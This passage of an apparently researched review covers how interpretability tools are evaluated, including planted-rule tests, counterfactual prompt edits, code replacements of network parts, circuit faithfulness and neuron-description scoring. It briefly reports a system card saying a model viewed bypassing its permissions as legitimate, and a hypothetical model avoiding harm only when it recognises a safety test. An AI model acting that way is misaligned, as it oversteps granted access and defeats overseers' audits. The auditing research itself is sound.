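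To test this, the researchers converted each tool's output into a score for each field. For 80 car models, they calculated how much of the variation in these scores came from the field's identity and how much more came from whether the field was part of the rule.

| Method | Explained by which field it is | Explained by whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 56% |
| Gradient | 5% | 19% |
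| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| SAE features weighted by rarity | 33% | 0.2% |
| SAE features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

One model followed the rule "yes if the car is used". For a used BMW, RelP gave the car's condition the highest score. The SAE output included features for the condition of goods, but also many for car brands, car models and safety. These features are active for almost any description of a car, so GPT-5.1 could not identify which of them affected the answer.

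This analysis also addresses the possibility that GPT-5.1 misread useful output. The researchers used each tool's scores directly, without a language model, to separate fields in the rule from the rest. The two gradient-based methods had areas under the ROC curve above 0.79 for every field, while the SAE scores averaged 0.50 to 0.51, no better than chance. At least in this form, the SAE output contained almost no information that a better predictor could have used.

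The researchers also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to build a better prediction method. It tested 78 versions over about 25 hours and gained only one or two points over RelP. More than 45 attempts failed, including several that used SAE features and attention weights.

The results may still underrate some tools and overrate others. The SAEs and the transcoders used for circuit tracing came from the original Gemma, so they may not represent what the models learned later. Mixing ordinary text into the training data to keep the models closer to the original did not help. But Wang and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that damage to the Pando models may have made the logit lens less effective. Gradients had an advantage because every relevant field was a phrase in the input, and they might be less useful if a decision depended on something the text only implied.

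### Behaviours that nobody planted

Pando controls what a model reveals about itself, but its rules are still planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use instead. Nobody knows the true cause of such a behaviour, but researchers can edit the prompt and measure whether the behaviour changes. The automated system they built for this, CHIVE, works in four steps:

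1. *Sample.* The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. *Screen.* Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour. It writes a yes/no question that a further model can use to detect the behaviour in a single answer.
3. *Investigate.* An agent based on Opus edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. The model answers each edited prompt another 30 times.
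4. *Verify.* A language model checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One prompt asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's answers usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

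Other edits helped narrow down the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error appeared in about 57% of answers, and with "multiplier" and "offset" in about 10%. Showing the function without the rest of the script made little difference. A comment explaining what the parameters do reduced the error rate only from 87% to 73%. Names that suggest the limits of a range apparently led Gemma to state those limits, even though it had done the arithmetic correctly.

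Karvonen and colleagues based the answer key on the agent's experiments rather than its explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out those in between. For example, renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent had selected each edit as worth testing.

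There is a gap between the thresholds because 30 answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/30) ≈ 13 points. A measured change of 50 points is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but an edit with a measured change of 15 points could sometimes have a real effect above 30 points. To reduce such errors, the researchers repeated the experiments and dropped the roughly 10% of claims that did not hold up. They also removed claims with vague causes or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

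### Three tools without uplift

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. When given an interpretability tool, it could also query the model's activations up to five times. With a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE, it could choose up to 32 tokens per query and read descriptions of their activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested NLAs, SAEs and activation oracles because all three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. They also repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The table shows how well the forecasts separated true claims from false ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve.

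| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions substantially worse. The tools also did not help with claims about a second model, Qwen3 8B, or with the unfiltered set of 4,433 claims about Gemma. Several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles and NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

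The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing that an edit would change and the behaviour itself, but the predictor could already see both in the conversation. It lacked information about how they were connected. A language model searched the NLA descriptions that the predictor had read for statements that one caused the other, and found them for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the predictor's forecasts improved the area under the curve by just 0.001.

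The predictor may have treated the missing connection as evidence that no connection existed. When NLA output changed the predictor's answer, the change was towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time. The predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one case, a user asked Gemma what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video streaming site. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Without the NLA, the predictor gave a 56% chance that changing the default would affect this behaviour, because "xqc" appeared nowhere else. The NLA described famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the name to Gemma's own knowledge and lowered its estimate to 32%. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

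The NLA helped in another case, where Gemma misread code produced by a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from compiled software. The NLA descriptions repeated the same wrong interpretation and never mentioned decompilers. The predictor correctly predicted that Gemma would make the mistake even without the surrounding code.

These results differ from those of audits of narrowly trained models, where a planted behaviour often shows up as a topic unrelated to the conversation. Something already in the prompt usually causes a natural behaviour, so there is no unrelated topic for a tool to find.

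### Whether the test was fair to the tools

The predictor could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and similar methods because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to forecast. The test therefore does not evaluate methods that rely on such changes. The highest achievable score is unknown, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them. The researchers therefore compare each tool with reading the conversation, not with a perfect score. They did not test gradients, the only white-box methods that helped in Pando. Gradients leave the model unchanged, although they estimate how it would respond to small changes.

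Another objection is that these questions don't require an interpretability tool, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and argue that any test with a reliable answer key will have the same limitation. Tools matter most when nobody can check their output, so researchers have to test them on similar questions whose answers they can check.

Marks, one of the researchers, commented on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the work, that he considered the test fair and had lowered his opinion of the tools' usefulness and reliability. But he did not think it tested the best case for interpretability, because the answers depend on parts of the prompt that are easy to edit. He gave the example of a model that refrains from serious harm only because it recognises a safety test. Researchers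 would need a realistic situation in which the model could do such harm, which is very hard to create.

Anthropic uses these tools for similar questions in its *system cards*, the reports it publishes about new models. One card stated that a model had viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise, which is a causal claim much like those in their test. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as no more than "suggestive evidence". Most case studies in system cards also don't compare the tools with someone who only read the conversation, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

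Supporters often argue that these tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four cases in which NLAs had suggested why a model behaved strangely. They gave two older versions of Opus only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause suggested by the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guesses easier. Still, the experiment suggests that a plausible hypothesis is often fairly easy to find without an NLA.

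### Strong and weak predictors

A predictor that handles a tool badly could hide the tool's value, as happened with some tools in AuditBench, so Karvonen and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They allowed the predictor between 2 and 10 queries per claim and between 16 and 64 tokens per query, and the differences from reading the conversation alone stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. For short conversations, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, so it could not miss the relevant ones. They also had Claude Fable 5, a more recent Anthropic model, work overnight on better instructions and settings for each tool. None of these changes produced any uplift.

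These checks make it unlikely that slightly better instructions would change the result. A predictor trained on the tools' output, like the agents in SimEvals, might still learn to use clues that Opus misses. The activations may also contain the information even though current tools do not output it.

Whether an explanation passes this test can also depend on the predictor's ability. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using explanations from CHIVE's investigations. Five language models of different abilities then predicted the effects of prompt edits with and without these self-explanations. The self-explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest worse. They were specific and confidently worded but often wrong, and strong predictors already did well from the conversation alone.

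The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B to answer yes or no to claims about its own behaviour. It became about as accurate as Opus 4.8, which only read the conversations. To test whether Qwen was using information about its own internal state, they trained a Llama model on the same claims about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. Each model had probably learned patterns in the other's behaviour, which was enough to forecast it well without any account of how the other model works.

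## Replacing parts of a network with code written from an explanation

Substitution tests check whether an explanation of part of a network describes its computation correctly by replacing that part with something built from the explanation. This is a more direct check than forecasting the model's outputs, since an incorrect explanation can still give accurate forecasts. In the strictest of these tests, the replacement is ordinary computer code, because people can read every step of it.

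### Three definitions of full understanding

In 2021, the foundation Open Philanthropy invited research proposals on AI alignment. Olah, in *Interpretability*, the description of one topic in that call, gave three possible meanings of fully understanding a network:

- Researchers have a theory of what every neuron does and can prove it layer by layer. They take their theories about one layer as given and show that the weights then produce the features they expect in the next.
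- Researchers have a theory that explains every weight. For example, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive at the bottom of the image and nowhere else, because cars have wheels at the bottom. Ideally, the theory would also predict weights that nobody had looked at yet.
- Researchers can write the weights by hand from their theory, without consulting the original network.

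The third definition amounts to a substitution test. The ban on consulting the original matters because anyone can reproduce a network by copying its weights without understanding it. Mills and colleagues had the same worry about an "explanation" that is just a copy of the model.

Olah wrote that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. The closest was InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Researchers had reverse-engineered about 30% of its neurons. All three definitions also apply to parts of a network, and Olah thought researchers had roughly met them for InceptionV1's curve detectors.

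### Writing a curve detector by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) studies how InceptionV1 detects curves. The final step uses ten neurons that work similarly but respond to curves at different angles. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes in a newsletter how the network builds these detectors. The first layers contain filters that respond to simple striped patterns at particular angles. Later layers combine these into detectors for lines and rough curves, and then into detectors for full curves. At each step, a detector has positive weights from the simpler detectors that lie along its outline. For example, an arch detector would have positive weights from detectors for rising lines on the left, a horizontal line at the top and falling lines on the right.

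The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but many of its neurons are rotated copies of one another. Someone who understands one copy understands the rest, which, according to Shah, reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

Olah wrote a small Python program to set the weights of an artificial version, which had hundreds of neurons over five layers and the same architecture as the original. Olah did not look at the original's weights while first writing the program. The researchers then showed both versions artificial curves with a range of angles and radii. The hand-written neurons responded much like the original ones, but they worked only in greyscale and handled colours and textures less well.

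The researchers also put the hand-written version inside InceptionV1 to test whether the rest of the network could use it, since similar responses to artificial curves do not show this. Setting the curve neurons to zero lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with the hand-written version recovered about half of this loss.

A simple formula expresses such results. If m is any measure of performance where higher is better, the share of lost performance that a replacement recovers is

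R = (m(replaced) − m(removed)) / (m(original) − m(removed))

A replacement that works as well as the original scores 1, and one that is no better than removing the part scores 0. Scores below 0 and above 1 are also possible. If the original accuracy is a, and the 3.3% is a fall in percentage points, accuracy is a − 3.3 without the curve neurons and about a − 1.65 with the hand-written ones. The original accuracy cancels out:

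R = ((a − 1.65) − (a − 3.3)) / (a − (a − 3.3)) = 1.65 / 3.3 = 0.5

### Why recovering half is hard to interpret

In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021) considered this experiment the most exciting part of the research on circuits. He called understanding parts of a network well enough to replace them without loss "the right game to be playing". He thought a successful replacement would be much stronger evidence than researchers had for anything else they believed they knew about neural networks. One reason is that a label such as "detects curves" fits many different functions, whereas a replacement has to produce, for every image, a specific number that the later layers can use.

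Christiano did not think the curve experiment had reached that standard. One problem was that the sample was small, so the result could be partly noise, though he doubted it was all noise. If a network is right about 70% of the time, its accuracy on 1,000 images has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points, almost as large as the 1.65 points that the replacement recovered. Testing all versions on the same images removes some of this noise, but a ratio of two small differences is still imprecise.

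Christiano also questioned the use of zeroed neurons as the baseline. The later layers of a network learn to work with the activations they normally receive, and a constant zero may disrupt them far more than the loss of information about curves would. A crude replacement that only gets the general level of activation right might then recover half the lost accuracy too. If holding each curve neuron at its average activation lowered accuracy by only 2 points, the hand-written version would score just (2 − 1.65) / 2 ≈ 0.18 against that baseline. He therefore thought that a replacement at least as good as the original would be much more informative than one that is half as good, since a crude replacement is unlikely to match the original.

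Curve detectors may also be among the easiest parts of the network to understand. Christiano suspected that replacing even one randomly chosen neuron could be much harder. But his largest reservation was that the researchers had put little effort into the experiment and could have got cleaner results with more work, such as adding colour.

He suggested three ways to make the task easier. Researchers could replace a neuron with any efficient function of the earlier neurons instead of setting weights in the original architecture. They could focus on a curve detector for a single angle. They could also repeatedly compare their version with the original and learn from the differences.

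The last suggestion conflicts with Olah's ban on consulting the original. Christiano accepted that the ban is a simple protection against cheating, but thought researchers would eventually have to give it up and judge for themselves whether they understood what they had written. That judgement gets harder as the code gets longer. A programmer who keeps adding corrections until the errors disappear may end up with code that works but that nobody understands, much like the network itself. Testing the finished code on new images would reveal corrections that fit only the old images, but it would not show whether anyone understands the code.

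Christiano expected this to matter because he thought many neurons would have no simple description. He still thought it was reasonable to try to write algorithms that people fully understand and that perform as well as the network, even if those algorithms are long.

### Building a new model from the descriptions

Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, proposed replacing the whole model instead of a few neurons. Developers would train a network they did not trust and describe the function of each of its parts. They would then change any part of the description they did not like, such as reasoning about human supervisors, and train a small new model for each part, using examples of people carrying out the described function. For a low-level part, people might mark the edges in an image. For a higher-level part, they might work out where the cars are from a description of where the windows,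 wheels and car bodies are. To reduce computation, developers could train a single model to imitate all the small models working together.

If developers only read an explanation and trust it, an error in it can hide a dangerous behaviour. Under this plan, they build the new model from the explanation, so the error should make the model perform worse, which ordinary testing can detect. This assumes that the new parts learn only what people showed them.

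Barnes also described how the size of the parts causes difficulty in every substitution test. Descriptions of very small parts, such as "this unit is active when both of its inputs are", can be accurate enough to preserve performance, but people cannot learn what the whole model is doing from thousands of them. A description of a large part is more informative, but people may not be able to describe the part precisely enough or carry out its function themselves. A high score with tiny parts is therefore easier to get and less useful than the same score with large ones.

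As a first experiment, Barnes suggested having people look at about 100 images and supply outputs in place of the curve or dog detectors. Researchers have since used language models to predict activations from text descriptions. Code avoids one uncertainty in such tests because it does not depend on how a person or a model interprets a sentence.

### Python programs for attention heads

Writing a circuit by hand takes experts a lot of time. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead had a language model write the code for every attention head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B.

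The programs imitate a head's *attention pattern*, a table of numbers that shows how much each token draws on each other token. Every row of the table sums to 1. In the sentence about Dallas, for example, a head might put 0.8 of the weight in the row for "is" on the token "Dallas". The head computes the table from its input activations as

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where Q and K are two sets of vectors that the head derives from the activations, d is their length, and the softmax function turns each row into positive numbers that sum to 1. The replacement program has to produce a similar table from the text alone.

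The researchers ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and recorded the attention patterns. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a list of the strongest connections from several sentences and asked it to write a Python function that would reproduce them. They scored the function on other sentences, showed Claude its best and worst results, and had it revise the function once. They added the version that scored higher on held-out text to a library, which ended up with 1,664 programs, one for each head. Model fees came to about $150.

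The score is a version of the intersection over union that Bau and colleagues used for image channels, adapted to numbers between 0 and 1. If Â is the program's table, then

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

with both sums over all pairs of tokens. Suppose a head's weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program's are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The smaller values sum to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7 and the larger ones to 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.3, so the IoU is 0.7/1.3 ≈ 0.54. The program has put 30% of the attention in the wrong place. In general, if a share w of the attention is in the wrong place, the IoU is (1 − w)/(1 + w), so a score of 0.7 means that about 18% is misplaced.

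Because the program Claude wrote for a head was rarely the best fit, the researchers also searched the library for the program that fitted each head best. This was a different program for 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's. The researchers report two sets of averages for these best programs, one in the main text and a lower set in an appendix.

| Model | Heads | Program written for the head | Best program (appendix) | Best program (main text) |
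|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 46% | 61% | 69% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 28% | 67% | 74% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | – | – | 79% |

In both sets of figures, the best programs fitted clearly better than random or uniform attention. They fitted BERT worst. Its heads can also attend to later tokens, which may make their patterns harder to describe. In every model, many heads scored below 60%.

The large gap between the first and second columns of percentages suggests that Claude often interpreted a particular head's examples poorly. The library worked because it contained general patterns, such as "attend to the first token", that suit many heads. A program that Claude wrote for one head can correctly describe another, but using it that way is closer to choosing from a list than to working out what each head does.

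### Heads that the model can do without

The researchers next replaced more and more heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads whose programs had the highest IoU. They measured the effect by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. In the most favourable result that Hayes and colleagues report, replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16%. This is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct next token by about 14%.

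This figure is hard to judge without knowing what result a bad explanation would have given. The researchers had sorted the programs into six categories, such as those that attend to the first token and those that follow grammar. They ran two controls, which replaced the same heads in the same order. In one, each head got a program from the wrong category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. In the other, the researchers set the heads' contributions to zero.

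The wrong programs are a weak control. A head with a wrong pattern sends misleading information to the rest of the model, so a replacement can do far better than a wrong program and still contribute nothing. The categories also overlapped more than the researchers intended, so some of the "wrong" programs may have been partly right.

Removing the heads is the more informative comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did better than removal at every level the researchers tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or removed, so up to that point there is no evidence that its programs preserved anything useful.

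The formula for recovered performance shows why. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, and replacing some heads with programs raises it to 11.6. If removing the same heads raises it to 14, the programs recover (14 − 11.6)/(14 − 10) = 60% of the loss. If removing them also raises it to 11.6, the programs recover nothing, even though the increase is still only 16%. If removing them has no effect, the denominator is zero, so the score is undefined and can't be used to distinguish a good program from one that does nothing.

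The order of replacement makes this problem worse. Many heads put nearly all of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a head an *attention sink* and think that this pattern often lets the head do almost nothing. A program that attends to the first token is very easy to write and fits these heads almost perfectly, so they are among the first that Hayes and colleagues replace. They acknowledge that the heads with the best explanations are therefore partly the ones that matter least.

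The same problem affects their results on six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover subjects such as science and common sense. Accuracy did not fall significantly until the researchers had replaced more than 30% to 40% of the heads, and they infer that their method captures almost the whole function of that many heads. But removing the heads gave nearly the same accuracy as replacing them, up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The tests also used only 200 questions per benchmark, which gives an accuracy of 50% a margin of error of about ±7 points, so moderate losses could have gone unnoticed. The stronger evidence for the programs is that replacing heads preserved more accuracy than removing them beyond these points, along with the perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

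Researchers could avoid much of the problem by first measuring how much the model's performance drops without each head, and then replacing only the heads whose removal causes a noticeable drop.

### What the programs do not replace

Even a perfect program would explain only which tokens a head draws on. The head also has weights that determine what information it takes from those tokens and how it writes this information into the activations at the new position. The researchers left these weights in place. A program can correctly specify that the token "is" draws on "Dallas" without specifying whether the head copies the city's name, the fact that it is in Texas, or something else.

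The code therefore replaces less of the network than the number of heads suggests. In each of GPT-2's pairs of attention and MLP layers, the attention heads hold a third of the weights and the MLP layer holds the rest. Half of a head's weights produce its attention pattern, and the other half handle the information it moves. Programs that produce the patterns for every head would replace only about a sixth of the weights in the layers, and programs for a quarter of the heads would replace about 4%.

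The programs can also call spaCy, a language-processing library that uses trained models to analyze grammar. "Attend to the subject of the verb" is a clear description, but the program doesn't show how the language model identifies the subject.

The hand-written curve detector was more complete in this respect because it covered every step from simple filters to curves, as well as the weights connecting those steps. It also dealt with one of the best-understood circuits in any network, whereas Hayes and colleagues tried to describe every head.

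### Tests that keep the circuit and replace the rest

In most tests of circuits, by contrast, researchers keep the components that they think carry out a task, with their trained weights, and replace the activations of everything else. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for such tests, with four tasks and four standard language models of different sizes.

In one of the tasks, a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". Each sentence comes with a *counterfactual*, a similar input that changes what the model must compute. To test a circuit, the researchers run the model on the original sentence but replace the activation of every component outside the circuit with its activation on the counterfactual. If the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the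 wrong one, the circuit contains most of what the model needs for the task.

The usual score, *faithfulness*, has the same form as the formula for recovered performance:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers, N is the full network, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the full network, −2 with every component replaced, and 3.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3.4 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.9.

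The formulas are similar, but their numerators measure different things. In the curve experiment, the numerator measured the performance of a replacement that a person had written from a description. In a circuit test, it measures the performance of the network's own components, so nobody's description affects it. Two researchers could find the same circuit and disagree about whether it copies the name that occurs only once or suppresses the repeated name, and both would get a faithfulness of 0.9. The test shows where in the network the computation happens, but it doesn't check any explanation of what the components do.

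Larger circuits are usually more faithful, and the whole network always has a faithfulness of 1, so Mueller and colleagues compare methods over circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. One measure is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, which is 0 for a perfect method. On this measure, random circuits scored about 0.7 on most tasks. The best method overall, *EAP-IG*, uses a version of integrated gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.00 for the sentences about Mary and John and for arithmetic, and 0.22 for difficult school science questions.

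Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small network that they had trained to contain a particular circuit, so they knew which connections belonged to it. There, the version of EAP-IG with the best faithfulness scores separated the circuit's connections from the others with an area under the ROC curve of 0.71. Several methods with worse faithfulness scores did better, up to 0.81. This result comes from only one artificial network, but it suggests that the most faithful circuit is not always the correct one.

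### Testing a claim about a variable

A second part of MIB tests descriptions without replacing any component with code. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that they think the model follows and say which activations hold each of its variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the model, and check whether both give the same new answer.

For two-digit addition, the algorithm adds the ones, carries a 1 if necessary, and adds the tens. The researchers run the model on "30 + 47", where there is nothing to carry, and save the activations that supposedly represent the carried digit. They then insert those activations while the model works on "17 + 25", where there is a 1 to carry. If the description is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Lindsey and colleagues did a less formal test of the same kind when they swapped Texas features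 for California ones.

The hypothesis about carrying did no better than chance in Gemma 2 2B and showed only faint signs of success in Llama 3.1 8B. The models may add in some other way, or the methods may have been applied in the wrong places. A hypothesis about multiple-choice questions did much better. Under this hypothesis, a model first works out the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. With *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the directions that best fit the hypothesis, changing the position variable in Gemma gave the predicted answer 79% of the time on average over the layers, and changing the letter variable did so 95% of the time.

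In these tests, SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations, and often did worse. For the answer letter in easy science questions, Gemma gave the predicted result 70% of the time with SAE features and 82% with ordinary dimensions. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the hypothesis it is meant to test. A good result with DAS therefore shows that suitable directions exist, but not that a researcher without the hypothesis would have found them.

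These experiments could refute the description in a way that measuring faithfulness could not, because the algorithm predicts a particular wrong answer. But they test only the variables that researchers choose to swap. The network still computes everything else, including steps the algorithm doesn't explain. For example, the algorithm for multiple-choice questions takes the position of the correct option from a table and doesn't explain how the model finds it.

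### How reliable the location is

Circuit tests do not test descriptions, and recent experiments show that even the conclusions about location drawn from them should be interpreted cautiously. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They asked whether a task uses the same components each time and whether other tasks use different ones.

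They found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, made up of the 10% of components that mattered most. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They measured *reuse*, the share of each example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure how specific the task's circuit was, they set it to zero and compared the loss of accuracy on its own task with the loss from removing other tasks' circuits. They did this for large components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) and for single neurons. They found the circuits with EAP-IG and with RelP, which was the most successful white-box tool in Pando.

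| Parts of the circuit | Method | Median reuse | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large components met the usual standards for importance to a task, because they were stable and removing one usually did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size. But for circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a different task's circuit did almost the same damage. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers that the model probably needs for almost everything. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but most of their neurons changed from one example to the next.

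The choice of method also affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. For large components, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. If a researcher reports a set of components as "the circuit for addition", another method may well find a different set, and the first set may also be needed for many other tasks.

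Li and Subramani point out that shared components need not be a defect, since a model may really use the same components for many tasks. In that case, researchers have located the circuit correctly but learned little about addition in particular. They would need a description of what the shared components do during addition and a way to test it.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs that the circuit receives. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this can give the worse of two circuits the higher faithfulness score. They measured faithfulness by how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automatic methods had found for four tasks in pretrained language models. For each pair, they checked whether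 the circuit that matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts also had the higher faithfulness score.

The results depended on whether the researchers replaced the excluded signals with activations from other prompts or set them to zero. The table shows how often the circuit rated more faithful matched the model's answers less well, and how many percentage points worse it was on average.

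| Method that found the circuits | Activations from other prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 44.1% (4.1 points) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1 points) | 37.6% (1.4 points) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9 points) | 39.9% (1.4 points) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0 points) | 42.9% (11.8 points) |

With activations from other prompts, most of these mistakes mattered little because the two circuits were almost equally good. With zeros, using faithfulness to choose between the circuits was not much better than choosing at random, and for Edge-SP the mistakes meant choosing a much worse circuit. Christiano similarly objected to using zeros as a baseline in the curve experiment, though that was a different kind of test.

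Some disagreement between the two measures is unavoidable. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the full model gives the right one a probability of 51%. A circuit that gives it 49% has a KL divergence of only about 0.001 from the model, but it chooses the wrong answer. If the model gives the right answer 99% and a circuit gives it 70%, the divergence is about 0.31, although both choose the same answer. So a circuit can rank higher than another on faithfulness but lower on answers, even when nothing is wrong with the test.

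To test whether the altered inputs also caused wrong rankings, Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. They restored some of the excluded signals to their values in the full model, without changing either circuit. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. They tried up to 50 sets for each pair, which made it easier to find one that worked by chance, but the check on new prompts rules out most such cases. The altered inputs therefore probably contributed to many of the wrong rankings.

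Replacing a small part with code should cause less of this distortion, because the rest of the network keeps its own activations. The hand-written curve detectors, for example, sent their output to layers that otherwise worked as usual. This advantage shrinks as researchers replace more parts. When programs replace a quarter of a language model's heads, the remaining heads receive inputs that did not occur in training, and some of the lost performance may come from how they process these inputs. Replacing one important head at a time would show more clearly which programs are wrong.

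## Replacing activations with what a text description implies

Most interpretability methods describe a network's parts in sentences, which can't run inside the network as code can. Researchers can test a sentence in a similar way by having a language model work out which activations it implies. They then compare these activations with the real ones, or replace the real ones with them and measure how well the network still performs.

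### Predicting activations from a description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the comparison as a scoring method called *simulation scoring*. GPT-4 sees some texts along with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of what activates the neuron. Then, given only the description and texts, it predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI published descriptions and scores for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model.

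Predictions can correlate highly with a neuron's activations and still be poor replacements for them. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 8 and the predictions are 0, 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is 1, but the predictions would give the rest of the network a signal only a quarter as strong as the real one.

High-scoring descriptions can also be wrong about what activates the neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8 (the top 0.6%). For each one, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit the description, and the researchers searched a large collection of text for other words and phrases that activated the neuron. On average, neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions (precision), and only 50% of the phrases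 that activated them fit the descriptions (recall). One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

Simulation scoring can miss such errors because each score is based on only ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%. The description will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to one of the two years it lists.

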